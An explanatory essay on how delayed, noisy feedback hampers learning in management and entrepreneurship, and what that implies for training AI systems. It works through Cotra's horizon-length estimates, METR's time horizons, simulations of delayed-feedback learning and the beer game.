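# Delayed and ambiguous feedback in management, strategy and entrepreneurship, and what it means for training AI

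## Why results in business come late, mixed with luck, or not at all

People who run companies get little feedback, meaning information about the results of their own actions. An executive who buys a competitor, a founder who picks a market and an investor who backs a start-up may wait years for a result. That result depends partly on things they did not control, and sometimes it never comes. Psychologists, economists and management scholars have studied how this affects human judgment since at least the 1970s. People who build AI systems became interested more recently, because some of their most effective training methods depend on large numbers of quick, clear results.

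In 1986, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman disputed economists' assumption that people learn to correct their errors. Effective learning, they argued, "requires accurate and immediate feedback" about which response suits which situation. They said managers and entrepreneurs often lack this feedback for four reasons. Results come late and are hard to trace to any single action. Chance makes results less reliable as feedback, especially where rare events matter. People often don't find out what the other option would have brought, and most important decisions happen only once. Tversky and Kahneman argued these points without measuring them, and their claim was fairly modest. They accepted that people do learn, but wanted proof before believing that experience would remove any particular error.

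### One price rise, followed for two years

Suppose a software company with 1,000 customers, each paying $1,000 a year, raises its price by 20% in January. New customers pay the higher price from the first day, so revenue climbs within weeks. Existing customers have annual contracts and can leave only at renewal. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, a twelfth of these customers decide each month whether to stay, and the last decide in December.

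Suppose a company with 1,000 customers raises its price from $1,000 to $1,200, and the share who leave at renewal goes from 10% to 20%. The first round of renewals brings in $960,000, compared with $900,000 at the old price, so the increase looks right. If customers keep leaving at the higher rate, the second round brings in $768,000, compared with $810,000 at the old price, and the increase looks wrong. Annoyed customers also talk to potential ones, and the effect on the company's reputation takes a year or so to show up in sales.

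Feedback delay is the time between a decision and the moment someone can observe its result. The delay is awkward here because the early measurement showed an effect in the opposite direction from the real one.

In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) tested automatic renewal at a large European newspaper. About 1.4 million readers who hit the paywall were offered a free or very cheap trial subscription. They were randomly assigned either a trial that became a paid subscription unless they cancelled or one that simply ended, so later differences between the groups could be credited to the type of offer. During the trial period, 35% fewer readers subscribed when the offer renewed automatically. Because of inertia, that group then spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed than the other for several months. By month 12 it was again behind the other group,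 and over the whole period 23% fewer of its readers ever subscribed. A manager who checked the results at month three would have reached the opposite conclusion about automatic renewal from one who checked at month eighteen.

The revenue results were also inconclusive. Cumulative revenue from the auto-renewal group stayed about 2.5 cents per reader higher, but by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced it. Only 0.45% of the readers held a subscription at any point, which helps explain why an experiment on 1.4 million people didn't settle the question.

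In month eight, one of the software company's competitors goes out of business. Customers who had meant to cancel stay because they have nowhere else to go, the competitor's customers arrive looking for a replacement, and revenue jumps. The company can't tell from its accounts how much of the increase came from the price rise and how much from the competitor's collapse. This is called confounding, which means that causes other than the decision also affect the result, so nobody can read the decision's effect from the result alone. Some of those causes are luck. Luck that affects each company separately averages out over many cases, but a boom doesn't, because it helps all the companies at once. A hundred companies that raised prices in the same good year could all wrongly credit the price rise for their growth.

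Luck also weakens the link between the quality of a decision and its result. Baron and Hershey (1988) wrote that an outcome alone cannot make a decision better unless the decision maker is clairvoyant. They accepted that an outcome can help indirectly in judging a decision, because it can change an observer's view of what the decision maker knew at the time.

Other confounding causes are inside the company. Subscription Insider's *The Reason You Give for a Price Increase Can Affect Churn* (2026) describes a ten-month field experiment on more than 1,600 customers of a Canadian self-storage firm. Customers who read that the increase reflected the market left at a rate 29.5% lower than customers who got no reason. Blaming operating costs worked about as well as giving no reason. So a company that blamed its costs and lost customers might conclude that the price was too high, when a different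 letter would have kept many of them. Michael Ryall and Olav Sorenson reach a similar conclusion with a formal model, summarized in UCLA Anderson Review. Even when employees do as they are told and some results show quickly, factors the manager cannot see make the manager's inferences unreliable. In one of their examples, storage costs fall first, and the saving later leads to a lost order.

Comparing customers after the fact can be misleading. Among the newspaper readers who took a trial, the share who went on to pay for at least a month was 1,200% higher with auto-renewal. Without the random groups, the newspaper might have had only that figure, which leaves out all the readers whom the auto-renewal offer drove away.

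The last obstacle is that some outcomes stay unresolved, either because nobody ever observes them or because informed people continue to interpret them differently. The software company's board cannot know whether the price rise was a good idea, because it cannot see how the same company would have done in the same market at the old price.

Broadcom's price rise at VMware shows how long people can argue over whether a price rise worked. Broadcom makes chips and business software, and VMware's software lets one physical server do the work of several. Broadcom completed its purchase of VMware in November 2023 and replaced permanent licences with subscriptions a month later, according to Gartner's *Prefer Lift-and-Optimize for Cloud Migration From Broadcom (VMware)* (2024). In 2024, 73% of customers expected their costs to at least double. CloudBolt's *CII Reality Report 2026* (2026), based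 on a January 2026 survey of 302 IT decision-makers at larger North American companies, found that costs had at least doubled for 14% and risen by more than 25% for 59%. Only 4% had left VMware completely, but 86% were cutting their use of it, according to heise online's *Two years after Broadcom acquisition*, which also reports that disentangling a company from the software typically took 18 to 24 months.

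The evidence on whether Broadcom's VMware price rise worked is mixed. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's infrastructure software revenue rose 29% from a year earlier to $8.75 billion, and resellers quoted in CRN's *VMware Price Hike Fears Are ‘Settling Down’ In AI Era* said customers were calming down. But that revenue figure covers more than VMware, and some of the growth may have had little to do with the price rise. The head of Broadcom's VMware Cloud Foundation division credited part of the momentum to customers moving work back from public clouds that had become more expensive. A few weeks later, *Nine in 10 VMware customer looking to switch vendors* (Hale, 2026) cited licensing costs as the reason customers wanted to leave.

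The two readings are compatible, because customers can look for alternatives without leaving VMware. They also come partly from interested parties, since the resellers make money from VMware and CloudBolt sells tools for managing the alternatives. There will be more evidence after a new wave of contracts expires in early 2027 (Curry, 2026, *VMware Renewals Put Broadcom Migration Pressure Back in Focus*). Gartner forecasts that VMware's market share will fall from around 70% in 2024 to about 40% in 2029. If CloudBolt is right that Broadcom expected to lose customers and meant to earn more from those who stayed, even that fall would not show that the plan failed.

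### What chess and programming have that pricing lacks

A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw under fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games against itself in a day. Code passes or fails its tests, often within seconds. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) note that the tasks AI agents now do well, such as fixing a reported bug, also have a clear goal, a short sequence of actions and quick feedback. They built a simulated start-up to test agents where costs are immediate but effects on revenue and reputation appear weeks later.

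Reinforcement learning depends on quick results. It trains a system by letting it act and strengthening the behaviour that earns a higher score, called the reward. In chess, the reward might be one point for a win and nothing for a loss. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that maps a situation to an action. A company's discount guidelines are a policy in the same sense, except that somebody wrote them down instead of learning them by trial and error.

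The hard part is credit assignment, or working out which earlier decision caused a later result. A chess player who loses on move 60 may have gone wrong with a careless pawn move on move 12, and one game won't reveal that. Over a million games, a program can detect the mistake because it loses more often after that pawn move than without it. The software company has only one history to learn from, and a competitor left the market partway through. Its managers may reason well about what happened, but they can't compare results across many attempts. Ajeya Cotra's model for forecasting AI progress includes a measure of this difficulty called effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a system must process before it's clear whether a small change made it better or worse.

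### How many results fit into a career

Pricing decisions show results sooner than most business decisions, but the newspaper trial still took 20 months to show its pattern, and VMware's customers needed up to two years before they could act on their annoyance.

Senior appointments take longer to judge. Differences in how chief executives perform often become clear between years three and five, according to The Official Board's *US CEO turnover accelerates and organizations adapt*, which summarizes research by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart. Comparable figures for executives one level below are scarce, but they had held their posts for only 4.7 years on average in the data behind QOSHE's *CEOs Stuck Around In A Tumultuous 2025* (2025). If their performance takes as long to judge, it becomes clear at about the time they leave. Among acquisitions, VMware is only one case, and an unusually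 large one, but three years after the deal closed it is still unclear whether it succeeded.

Venture capital funds, which pool investors' money to buy stakes in young companies, normally promise to finish in ten years. Diane Mulcahy of the Kauffman Foundation, an investor in such funds, reported in Institutional Investor that only 7% of more than 100 technology funds had done so. The median fund took a little over 14 years. Those data are from 2013, but newer figures do not suggest that funds have become faster. Walker (2026), in *How Long Do LPs Wait for VC Funds to Return Capital*, found that 16% of funds started in 2017 had paid back their investors' original money by the end of 2025. Single investments reach an outcome sooner, but at different speeds. According to AVC's *Seven to Ten Years* (2019), a venture investor's reading of more than 1,000 early-stage deals, losses come first and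 real payouts take seven to ten years. After four years, an investor has therefore seen many of a portfolio's failures but few of its successes.

Founders wait about as long. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the average time to the sale of a company at seven to eight years. The median age of companies listing on the US stock market was 5 years in 1999, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 (Ritter, 2025, *Initial Public Offerings*). Both figures leave out companies that were never sold or listed, and founders who fail often find out sooner.

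Dividing a 30-year career by these delays gives a rough count of complete episodes, meaning a decision together with its readable result:

| Kind of work | Time to a readable result | Episodes in 30 years, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a price | 20 to 24 months | 15 to 18 |
| Appointing a chief executive | 3 to 5 years | 6 to 10 |
| Making a large acquisition | more than 3 years | fewer than 10 |
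| Starting a company and selling it | 7 to 8 years | about 4 |
| Starting a company and listing it | 12 years | 2 |
| Running a venture fund | 14 years | 2 |

The table's 30 years is far too long for chief executives, almost none of whom stay in the job that long. *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker* (Chen, 2026) reports that those who left large US companies in 2025 had served a median of 6.2 years, and that incoming chief executives were 55 on average and outgoing ones 62. Few become chief executive a second time. In Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), 84% of the year's new chief executives were first-timers, and Fortune (2026) suggests that exorbitant pay may be one reason, as few need the money. Someone in the post for six years might see one large acquisition through, perhaps two. According to strategy+business's *Making Better Decisions over Time*, some strategic decisions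 come up only once in a career, and deliberate practice, the cycle of acting, getting feedback and adjusting, does not help with those.

Investors can see more completed results than the table shows by running overlapping funds. A partner who raises a new fund every three years will see six of them finish within 30 years. But the first finishes in year 14, when the partner has already raised four more. Overlapping funds also go through the same booms and slumps, so the six results are not six separate lessons.

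People with little experience of their own can learn from other people's by using base rates. A base rate is how common an outcome is in a whole group, before anything is known about a particular case. The base rate for technology funds finishing within ten years was 7%, so a fund manager who feels 80% sure of finishing in that time would need an unusual reason to be that confident.

Whether such confidence deserves trust depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time. Checking this also requires resolved cases. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges would contain the truth in three or fewer of five cases about 26% of the time, so a score of three out of five is only weak evidence of overconfidence. The venture partner with a new fund every three years would need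 26 years to collect five finished funds.

Some people still seem to be good at this work, or at least have results that suggest it. How well do investors, executives and founders learn from so few results, when those results are so ambiguous? What could an AI system learn the same work from? The most obvious candidate is the final results, provided somebody can wait for enough of them.

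## What slow feedback would cost an AI system trained only on final results

A founder who sells each company after seven or eight years sees about four complete results in a career. A machine that learned only from such results would need vastly more of them. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives an idea of how many. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI system, meaning one that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. The paper isn't about business, but one term in its formula accounts for how much slow feedback increases the computation needed, and the increase is enormous when the feedback is a company's final result.

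### The formula

Training computation = F × H × K × P^α

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Arithmetic operations the system performs per subjective second | 10¹⁶ |
| H | Effective horizon length, in subjective seconds | anywhere from one second to several years |
| P | Parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| K and α | Constants that turn the number of parameters into a number of horizons | 1,700 and 0.8 |

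A subjective second is roughly the amount of experience a person takes in during one second. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), which Cotra converts into about 3,000 subjective years of reading. The training took far less time because computers process text faster than people do.

Cotra's central guess for the human brain was 10¹⁵ operations a second, and she allowed an AI system ten times as many. She calculated P from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, and the result was slightly below the number of connections in a human brain. K and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with the number of parameters. Since α is 0.8, a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

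With these values, K × P^α is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴, so the system needs about 650 trillion horizons of experience, each H seconds long.

### What H means

Training makes a small change to the parameters, checks whether the system got better, and repeats. Cotra's "horizon", H, is the amount of experience each check takes, not how far ahead the system plans.

Suppose a small change makes a language model more likely to write "their" than "there" in a certain kind of sentence. The next word of the training text shows whether that was right, so H is tiny. Now suppose the change makes a system that runs a software company slightly more likely to raise prices. Early revenue can be misleading and later revenue can depend heavily on luck, so the system would have to see many price rises before it could tell whether the change had helped.

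So H is related to feedback delay but can be much longer. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's list of things that lengthen H, including slow consequences, rare or noisy signals, chance, and unusual situations that matter a great deal when they occur. Two decisions with the same one-year delay can have very different values of H if luck plays a larger part in one of them.

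The formula makes the cost proportional to H:

| Length of one horizon | Operations needed for training |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 hour | 2.3 × 10³⁴ |
| 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| 7.5 years (starting and selling a company) | 1.5 × 10³⁹ |

Cotra's own estimates, which also allow for uncertainty in the other terms, range from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸, compared with about 10²³ for GPT-3. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought every value from one second to several years was plausible.

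Cotra based her argument for the long end on evolution. A transformative system would have to pick up unfamiliar skills about as quickly as people do, and she doubted that researchers could design such a learning method by hand, so training would have to find it. Natural selection produced this ability in people by testing small changes over whole generations, so judging a small change to a machine's ability to learn might also take months or years of experience. In 2020, she also estimated the cost of a much easier case, a network of 3 billion parameters that could learn a new video game as fast as a person. With an H of one hour, training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $200 million.

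### 650 trillion company-years

For business, collecting results would be a difficulty as well as computation. If one horizon is a year in the life of a company, the system needs 650 trillion company-years of results. Even if a billion companies reported their results to its trainers every year, collecting enough would take 650,000 years.

Even with a trillion parameters instead of 300 trillion, the same formula gives 6.8 trillion horizons, or 6,800 years of reports from the billion companies.

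A chess program avoids this problem because it can play faster than people do. Cotra similarly assumed that a system trained with long horizons would have to run much faster than real time and could get only a tiny part of its experience from interacting with people. But even a faster system would have to wait a year to learn whether customers on annual contracts renew.

She also pointed out that a system need not keep computing while it waits. An AI investor might spend two subjective days studying a start-up, invest, and do nothing more until the company is sold seven years later. It would then need computing for two days instead of seven years, a reduction of more than a thousandfold. But it would need just as many start-ups and would wait just as long for each. Cotra suggested that much of a venture capitalist's job might have a natural horizon of hours or days, because it consists of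 fairly separate episodes of looking at a company and deciding whether to invest. Although looking at a company takes days, finding out whether the decision was right takes years, unless somebody has a quicker way to judge it.

### Ways to get by with fewer final results

Cotra argued that H could be much shorter than a year, in large part because there are quicker ways to judge an action than waiting for its final results. Children brush their teeth because adults approve, long before they see the benefits. Similarly, an experienced manager could grade a proposed price rise the same day, or the system could imitate good managers' past decisions. Learning to predict a manager's grades may also be easier than learning to manage. If so, a modest number of human grades could train a small grading model, which could then grade the larger system as often as needed.

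Grading works only if the graders know what leads to good results. Adults have excellent evidence about what keeps teeth healthy, but managers have seen perhaps 15 price changes play out, and the effects of each were mixed up with everything else that happened to the company.

Cotra also suggested building long decisions out of short steps of reasoning. In her example, an owner sells a company because the offer is good. The offer is good because the company isn't worth that much, and it isn't worth that much because it would need many more users and the owner has no good ideas for finding them. Researchers could train a system on steps of that size, have it string many together, and then train it to reach the same conclusion directly. She compared this to the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. But AlphaZero's training also used the result of each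 game, and the owner will never find out what the company would have become without the sale. Logical steps can still lead to a bad decision if one of them rests on a false belief about the market, and checking the logic won't expose that belief.

Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones without further training. Someone who has learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length, and Cotra expected a large enough network to do the same after practising on shorter sums. In business, a system that can keep a month's accounts can probably keep ten years' accounts. But predicting this month's cancellations seems less likely to teach a system how a price rise affects a company's reputation two years later, because that depends on people who haven't yet had time to react.

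Her most interesting suggestion was that the slow lessons might be few and simple. She imagined a simulated creature with a complicated body that earns a reward only if it keeps moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all is hard, but each attempt gets a quick answer. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps per attempt, but there is almost nothing to learn. If N examples have a horizon of one step and M examples have a horizon of 10,000, the average is:

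H = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million short examples and 100 long ones, both parts of the sum equal one million, so the long examples only double the total and H is about 2. With 10,000 long examples instead of 100, H rises to about 100.

OpenAI's program for the video game Dota became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, even though a game lasts about 20. According to Cotra, this was largely because its superb fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. If so, a system can win without learning good strategy. A company with excellent sales and customer service might also do well for years under a mediocre plan, and an AI system would then learn very little about planning from its results.

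How much slow material does running a company contain? The answer changes the numbers more than anything else. If even 1% of the 650 trillion examples had to be year-long company results, the system would still need 6.5 trillion of them. If, on the other hand, everything that only final results can teach would fit into 1,000 parameters, the formula gives about 430,000 results, which is at least imaginable. (That stretches the formula far beyond the large networks it describes, so the figure is only an illustration.)

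Cotra first leaned towards the view that the slow examples would account for most of the cost, but ended up very unsure. In one version of her calculation, a fixed share of the examples goes to the quickest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next quickest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years to judge. H averages 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, and nobody knows what the share is for running a company.

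### Whether anyone can measure H

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, reported tentative results on whether H could be estimated precisely. Balancing a pole on one hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years. Taken at face value, this difference could make H up to 100 million times longer for running a company than for balancing a pole. The researcher doubted that such a number could be used to predict the cost of training.

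The horizon, H, depends on how a system is trained. Developers can start it on easy, quick tasks before moving to slower ones, or build on what it learned elsewhere. Language models already learn to predict the next word first and get slower kinds of feedback later. Applying the horizon of the whole job to all of training would therefore overstate the cost.

Measuring H directly is also hard. It would take many careful experiments, which only a handful of organisations could run, and only for training methods that already exist. Even OpenAI has made mistakes in such experiments. The alternative is to think about the job and guess how long its feedback takes. In a discussion below the article, the researcher argued that such guesses are probably too high for running a company, because many of its feedback loops are much shorter than months.

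Some parts of running a business do seem to give quick feedback. A manager finds out within minutes whether a sales pitch is going badly, within days whether an advertisement brings in customers, and within weeks whether a new employee can do the job. The AI Futures Project similarly describes Mark Zuckerberg's 20 years at Facebook as a series of stages, such as writing the website, raising money and hiring, with at most a vague larger plan.

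But a short loop gives feedback only on short-term results. A company can tell from the number of customers who sign this week whether its pitch works, but it learns little about whether it should be selling to those customers at all. A short loop can also mislead, as it did in the newspaper's trial of automatic renewal. The Epoch researcher admitted that nobody knows how to divide a long job into shorter loops or how much each loop matters, so the argument lowers the estimate of H by an unknown amount.

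### How the forecast has held up

Cotra's headline forecast put transformative AI around the 2050s, which now looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reassessment from Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error mainly to algorithms improving faster than expected. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient in their use of computation each year, but the gain was about 200% a year. Together with larger computers, this made the computation effectively available for training grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

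H had surprisingly little effect on the forecast date because the very long and very short horizons roughly cancelled out in Cotra's average. A version of the forecast that keeps only horizons of hours to days gives almost the same date. But for a company that wants to train a system on its own results, the difference between a one-second horizon and a one-year horizon is still a factor of 30 million.

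Astral Codex Ten also doubts that AI will need horizons of years, because people can split most projects into pieces that take less than a year each. Many employees of AI laboratories may stay for less than a year, and their work is still valuable. This is a good example of dividing up work, but dividing up a project doesn't make its final result arrive any sooner. When an employee leaves after ten months, somebody else has to judge whether their work helped the project, either by waiting for the result or by relying on experience from earlier projects.

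The same article compares Cotra's horizons with measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and concludes that the shortest horizons are "ruled out" because AI can already do tasks that take people hours. This confuses the length of the tasks a system can do with Cotra's H, which describes the feedback during training. A system trained on very quick feedback might still be good at long tasks.

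### METR's time horizon measures something else

METR's time horizon is how long a task takes people when an AI system succeeds at it 50% of the time. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then see which ones the AI can do. METR warns that the figure is not how long an AI can work on its own, since the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. The time horizon varies by a factor of 40 to 100 between software tasks and tasks that involve looking at a computer screen.

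The figure has risen very quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, although the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

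The length of a task doesn't determine how slow its feedback is. A programmer may need a week to write software whose tests run in a minute, while a manager can choose a new price in an afternoon and wait 20 months to learn whether it was a good one. The programmer's task would count as 40 hours on METR's scale and the manager's as perhaps three, but the programmer gets much better feedback. Even a time horizon of a year therefore wouldn't show that a system sets prices well.

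METR's newer tests include some work that calls for judgment, and the models did worse on it. In one test, the models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, links this to training, because reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is badly defined or slow to confirm. One test of evaluation design is weak evidence about business, but success in running a company is also badly defined and slow to confirm.

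### What training costs now

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the best available, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the earlier training on text. The largest models may have used more. A commenter on the Shortform guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10²⁶, which would include the model that reached 12 hours on METR's scale.

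The low end of Cotra's range, 10³¹, is 100,000 times the 10²⁶ that Anthropic reported. Part of the gap comes from her use of 2020 algorithms. If efficiency has tripled every year since, the one-second estimate falls from 6.5 × 10³⁰ to about 9 × 10²⁷, still about 90 times Anthropic's figure. The one-year estimate falls to about 3 × 10³⁵, about three billion times Anthropic's figure.

Cotra was estimating the compute needed to train a system that could transform the whole economy, so a model that can do a day's programming and took less compute to train doesn't prove her wrong. It does show that useful AI doesn't take 10³⁸ operations to train, and that models can learn to do a great deal of valuable work, including tasks that take people many hours, with far less compute than her long-horizon estimates suggest.

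Anthropic's figure is much less informative about running companies. The low cost is evidence that training on quick feedback is effective, since software tests and mathematical proofs can supply huge numbers of results cheaply. It doesn't show how a system would learn what only a company's later results reveal. Existing models may have picked up some of this from books, case studies and the reasoning of experienced managers, in which case they need far fewer company-years than the formula implies. But those managers learned from delayed results too, and some may have drawn the wrong lesson because of the delay.

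## How delay leads learners to the wrong strategy

People can learn the wrong lesson from delayed results even when luck plays no part. Suppose a factory makes 100 pumps a month, and its manager moves some of the workers' hours from production to maintenance and improving working methods. Output falls to 90 at once. After a year, breakdowns become rarer, and output rises to 115 and stays there. By month 20 the factory has made up the lost output, and from then on it is ahead.

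A manager who expects results within three months sees output of 90 in month three and cancels the programme. Output immediately returns to 100, which looks like proof that the programme was a mistake. The manager may then cut routine maintenance, and output rises to 105. The extra breakdowns come a year later, by which time the manager has changed several other things and can blame any of them.

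This pattern is called worse-before-better. Training staff and improving a product often follow it too, because they cost money now and bring returns later. *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman) describes a plant manager who expects process improvement to take three months when it takes about a year. The idea came from fieldwork at a manufacturing company, where pressing people to work harder raised output for a while. Managers there came to believe that the workers were lazy and that improvement programmes could not succeed, even where neither was true.

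### Four learning rules and one mistaken belief

To see whether delay alone could do this, Rahmandad and colleagues simulated a manager who divides a fixed amount of labour among three activities. They made the task easy. Output had a single smooth peak, at a split of one half, one third and one sixth, and it did not depend on chance. The manager had 240 periods to find the peak, which would be 20 years if a period were a month. They tried four learning rules, from crude to sophisticated:

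| Learning rule | What it does | Share of the best output reached with no delay | Percentage points lost per period of error about the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Puts more labour into whatever came before high output | 93.8% | 0.7 |
| Myopic search | Tries a nearby split and keeps it if output improves | 97.4% | 1.2 |
| Correlation | Does more of whatever has risen and fallen with output | 99.8% | 1.8 |
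| Regression | Fits a statistical model to all past results | 99.7% | 2.6 |

Next they delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the simulated manager still assumed it worked immediately. As the delay grew, all four rules eventually did worse on average than choosing a random split and never changing it, which gave 74.5% of the best output. The last column comes from 3,000 further runs that also varied many other settings. The regression rule lost the most per period of error, even though it started with the correct form of the relationship between labour and output and was wrong only about the timing.

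Many of the simulated managers also stopped experimenting. They had reached a split where every small change seemed to make things worse, and their results didn't show how much better they could have done.

*Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009), the published version of this work, also reports that all four rules reliably found the best split when the manager judged the delay correctly. So most of the harm in this task came from misjudging the delay.

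### Why a longer delay makes learning so much harder

In other tasks the length of the delay matters a great deal in itself. When a payoff depends on the last several actions, a firm can't judge any one of them separately. With three possible actions and a delay of K periods, it has 3^K recent histories to learn about: 3 for a delay of one period, 81 for four periods and 729 for six. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, simulated firms in this position and found that the time they took to settle on a strategy fitted a simple formula:

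time ≈ 10.8 × e^(0.964 × K)

Each extra period of delay multiplied the learning time by about 2.6. At that rate, a firm that waits six periods for a result takes about 120 times as long to learn as a firm that waits one.

Most of these firms didn't settle on the best strategy either. That strategy was to repeat one action for K periods, earn nothing, and then switch to another action that collected the payoff. Because the early steps earned nothing, firms gave them low values and often dropped them before reaching the payoff. With a delay of four periods, only one of ten randomly chosen runs settled on the best strategy. The others kept repeating a worse cycle of actions that had happened to earn a payoff early on.

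Most firms overcame this when they experimented for much longer. With a delay of six periods, 84% of the firms found the best strategy if they chose at random for the first 60% of a run of 24,000 periods. That random phase would last 1,200 years if each period were a month.

### People choosing between quick and slow profits

People behave in a similar way. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) ran two experiments in which participants managed a simulated service firm, deciding how much to pay staff and how to organise the work. The firm could do well either with cheap labour and simple, standardised tasks or with well-paid, well-trained staff in more demanding jobs. Rahmandad and Ton had found the same two successful strategies in *If higher pay is profitable, why is it so rare?*, which modelled service firms from case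 studies. In the simulation, the high-pay strategy was 50% more profitable in the long run but cost money up front.

The short paper *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports on the online participants. The researchers recruited 859 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. A third passed a strict test of attention and understanding, and 249 completed the experiment attentively. Each participant ran the firm for four rounds of 24 quarters and then named a final strategy, with a reward for good long-term performance. The researchers randomly assigned participants short or long delays, with or without random noise in the profits.

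Long delays moved people towards a cheap-labour strategy, and most of those who faced them ended up using it. Without noise in profits, long delays reduced the final strategy's performance by 3,448 units on the simulation's scale. Noise reduced it by 1,603 units when delays were short, but by only about 230 when they were long. Delay therefore did more damage than noise, but delay, noise, age, education, work experience and the other measured factors together accounted for only 7% of the variation in performance between people.

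Experienced managers also moved towards quick returns when delays were long. Rahmandad and Gary found that managers were more confident than other participants in the strategies they brought with them. When the simulated firm worked differently from what the managers expected, they did worse than people without their experience. The result depends on that mismatch, so it doesn't show that experience is useless. But a manager who learned from misleading early results would bring similarly wrong expectations to the next job.

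### The beer game

The classic experiment on ignored delays is the beer distribution game, which MIT developed for teaching. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each orders beer from the next one up the chain. An order takes at least four weeks to arrive. A case in storage costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar a week. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5 and eight a week from then on, but only the retailer sees what they buy.

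Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 teams of students and business executives. Their costs were on average ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information, although he had tuned that rule by simulation beforehand. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but the factories' weekly orders peaked at 32 on average. The teams ran short of stock, then built up huge surpluses.

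The players kept ordering because the beer they had already ordered hadn't arrived. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes. He estimated that players accounted for only 34% of the beer already on its way.

Afterwards, he asked them to draw what customers had bought. Most drew a rise followed by a fall, and some refused to believe the real figures. Few thought that their own orders had caused the swings, and many said that better forecasts of demand would have helped. But working on forecasts would not have removed the swings, which still appeared when Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, told every player how demand would vary.

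Fu and Gonzalez found that performance in the beer game improved significantly with repeated practice. But a session of Sterman's game fits 36 weeks of ordering into 90 minutes. A real manager would need almost seven years to get the practice that ten sessions provide in about two working days.

### How a machine passes credit backwards

Reinforcement learning has two standard tools for late rewards: discounting and value estimates. Discounting makes a reward count for less the further away it is. The system multiplies it by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of waiting. Here is what a reward of 100 is worth when it is 100 steps away:

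| Discount factor per step | Value now of a reward of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 90 |

A system with a discount factor of 0.95 will take a reward of 1 now over a reward of 100 that arrives 100 steps later, while a system with a factor of 0.99 will wait. The length of a step also matters. With a factor of 0.99, a result 20 months away keeps 82% of its value if each step is a month, but only about 0.2% if each step is a day. A developer who switches a system from monthly to daily decisions without changing the discount factor could unintentionally make it nearly ignore next year's results.

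Setting the factor close to 1 only partly solves the problem. Distant rewards depend more on luck, and in Rahmandad's simulations very high factors made firms do worse. Paths that had already produced rewards looked so much better than untried ones that the firms gave up too quickly on steps that would have been rewarded later.

Discounting settles how much a late reward counts, but it doesn't solve credit assignment. For that, the system keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation, and updates it after every step:

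new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the best next action)

Here γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which controls how much each experience changes the estimate. An action that brings no immediate reward can still gain value if it leads to a state that already has value.

*From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* (Denrell, Fang and Levinthal, 2004) uses this rule from computer science to study how organisations learn. Its simulated organisation searches a maze of 1,024 positions, only one of which has a payoff. The first time the organisation finds the payoff, only the last move gains value. When it later reaches the position before that move, the move that brought it there gains some value too. Credit therefore spreads backwards one step at a time.

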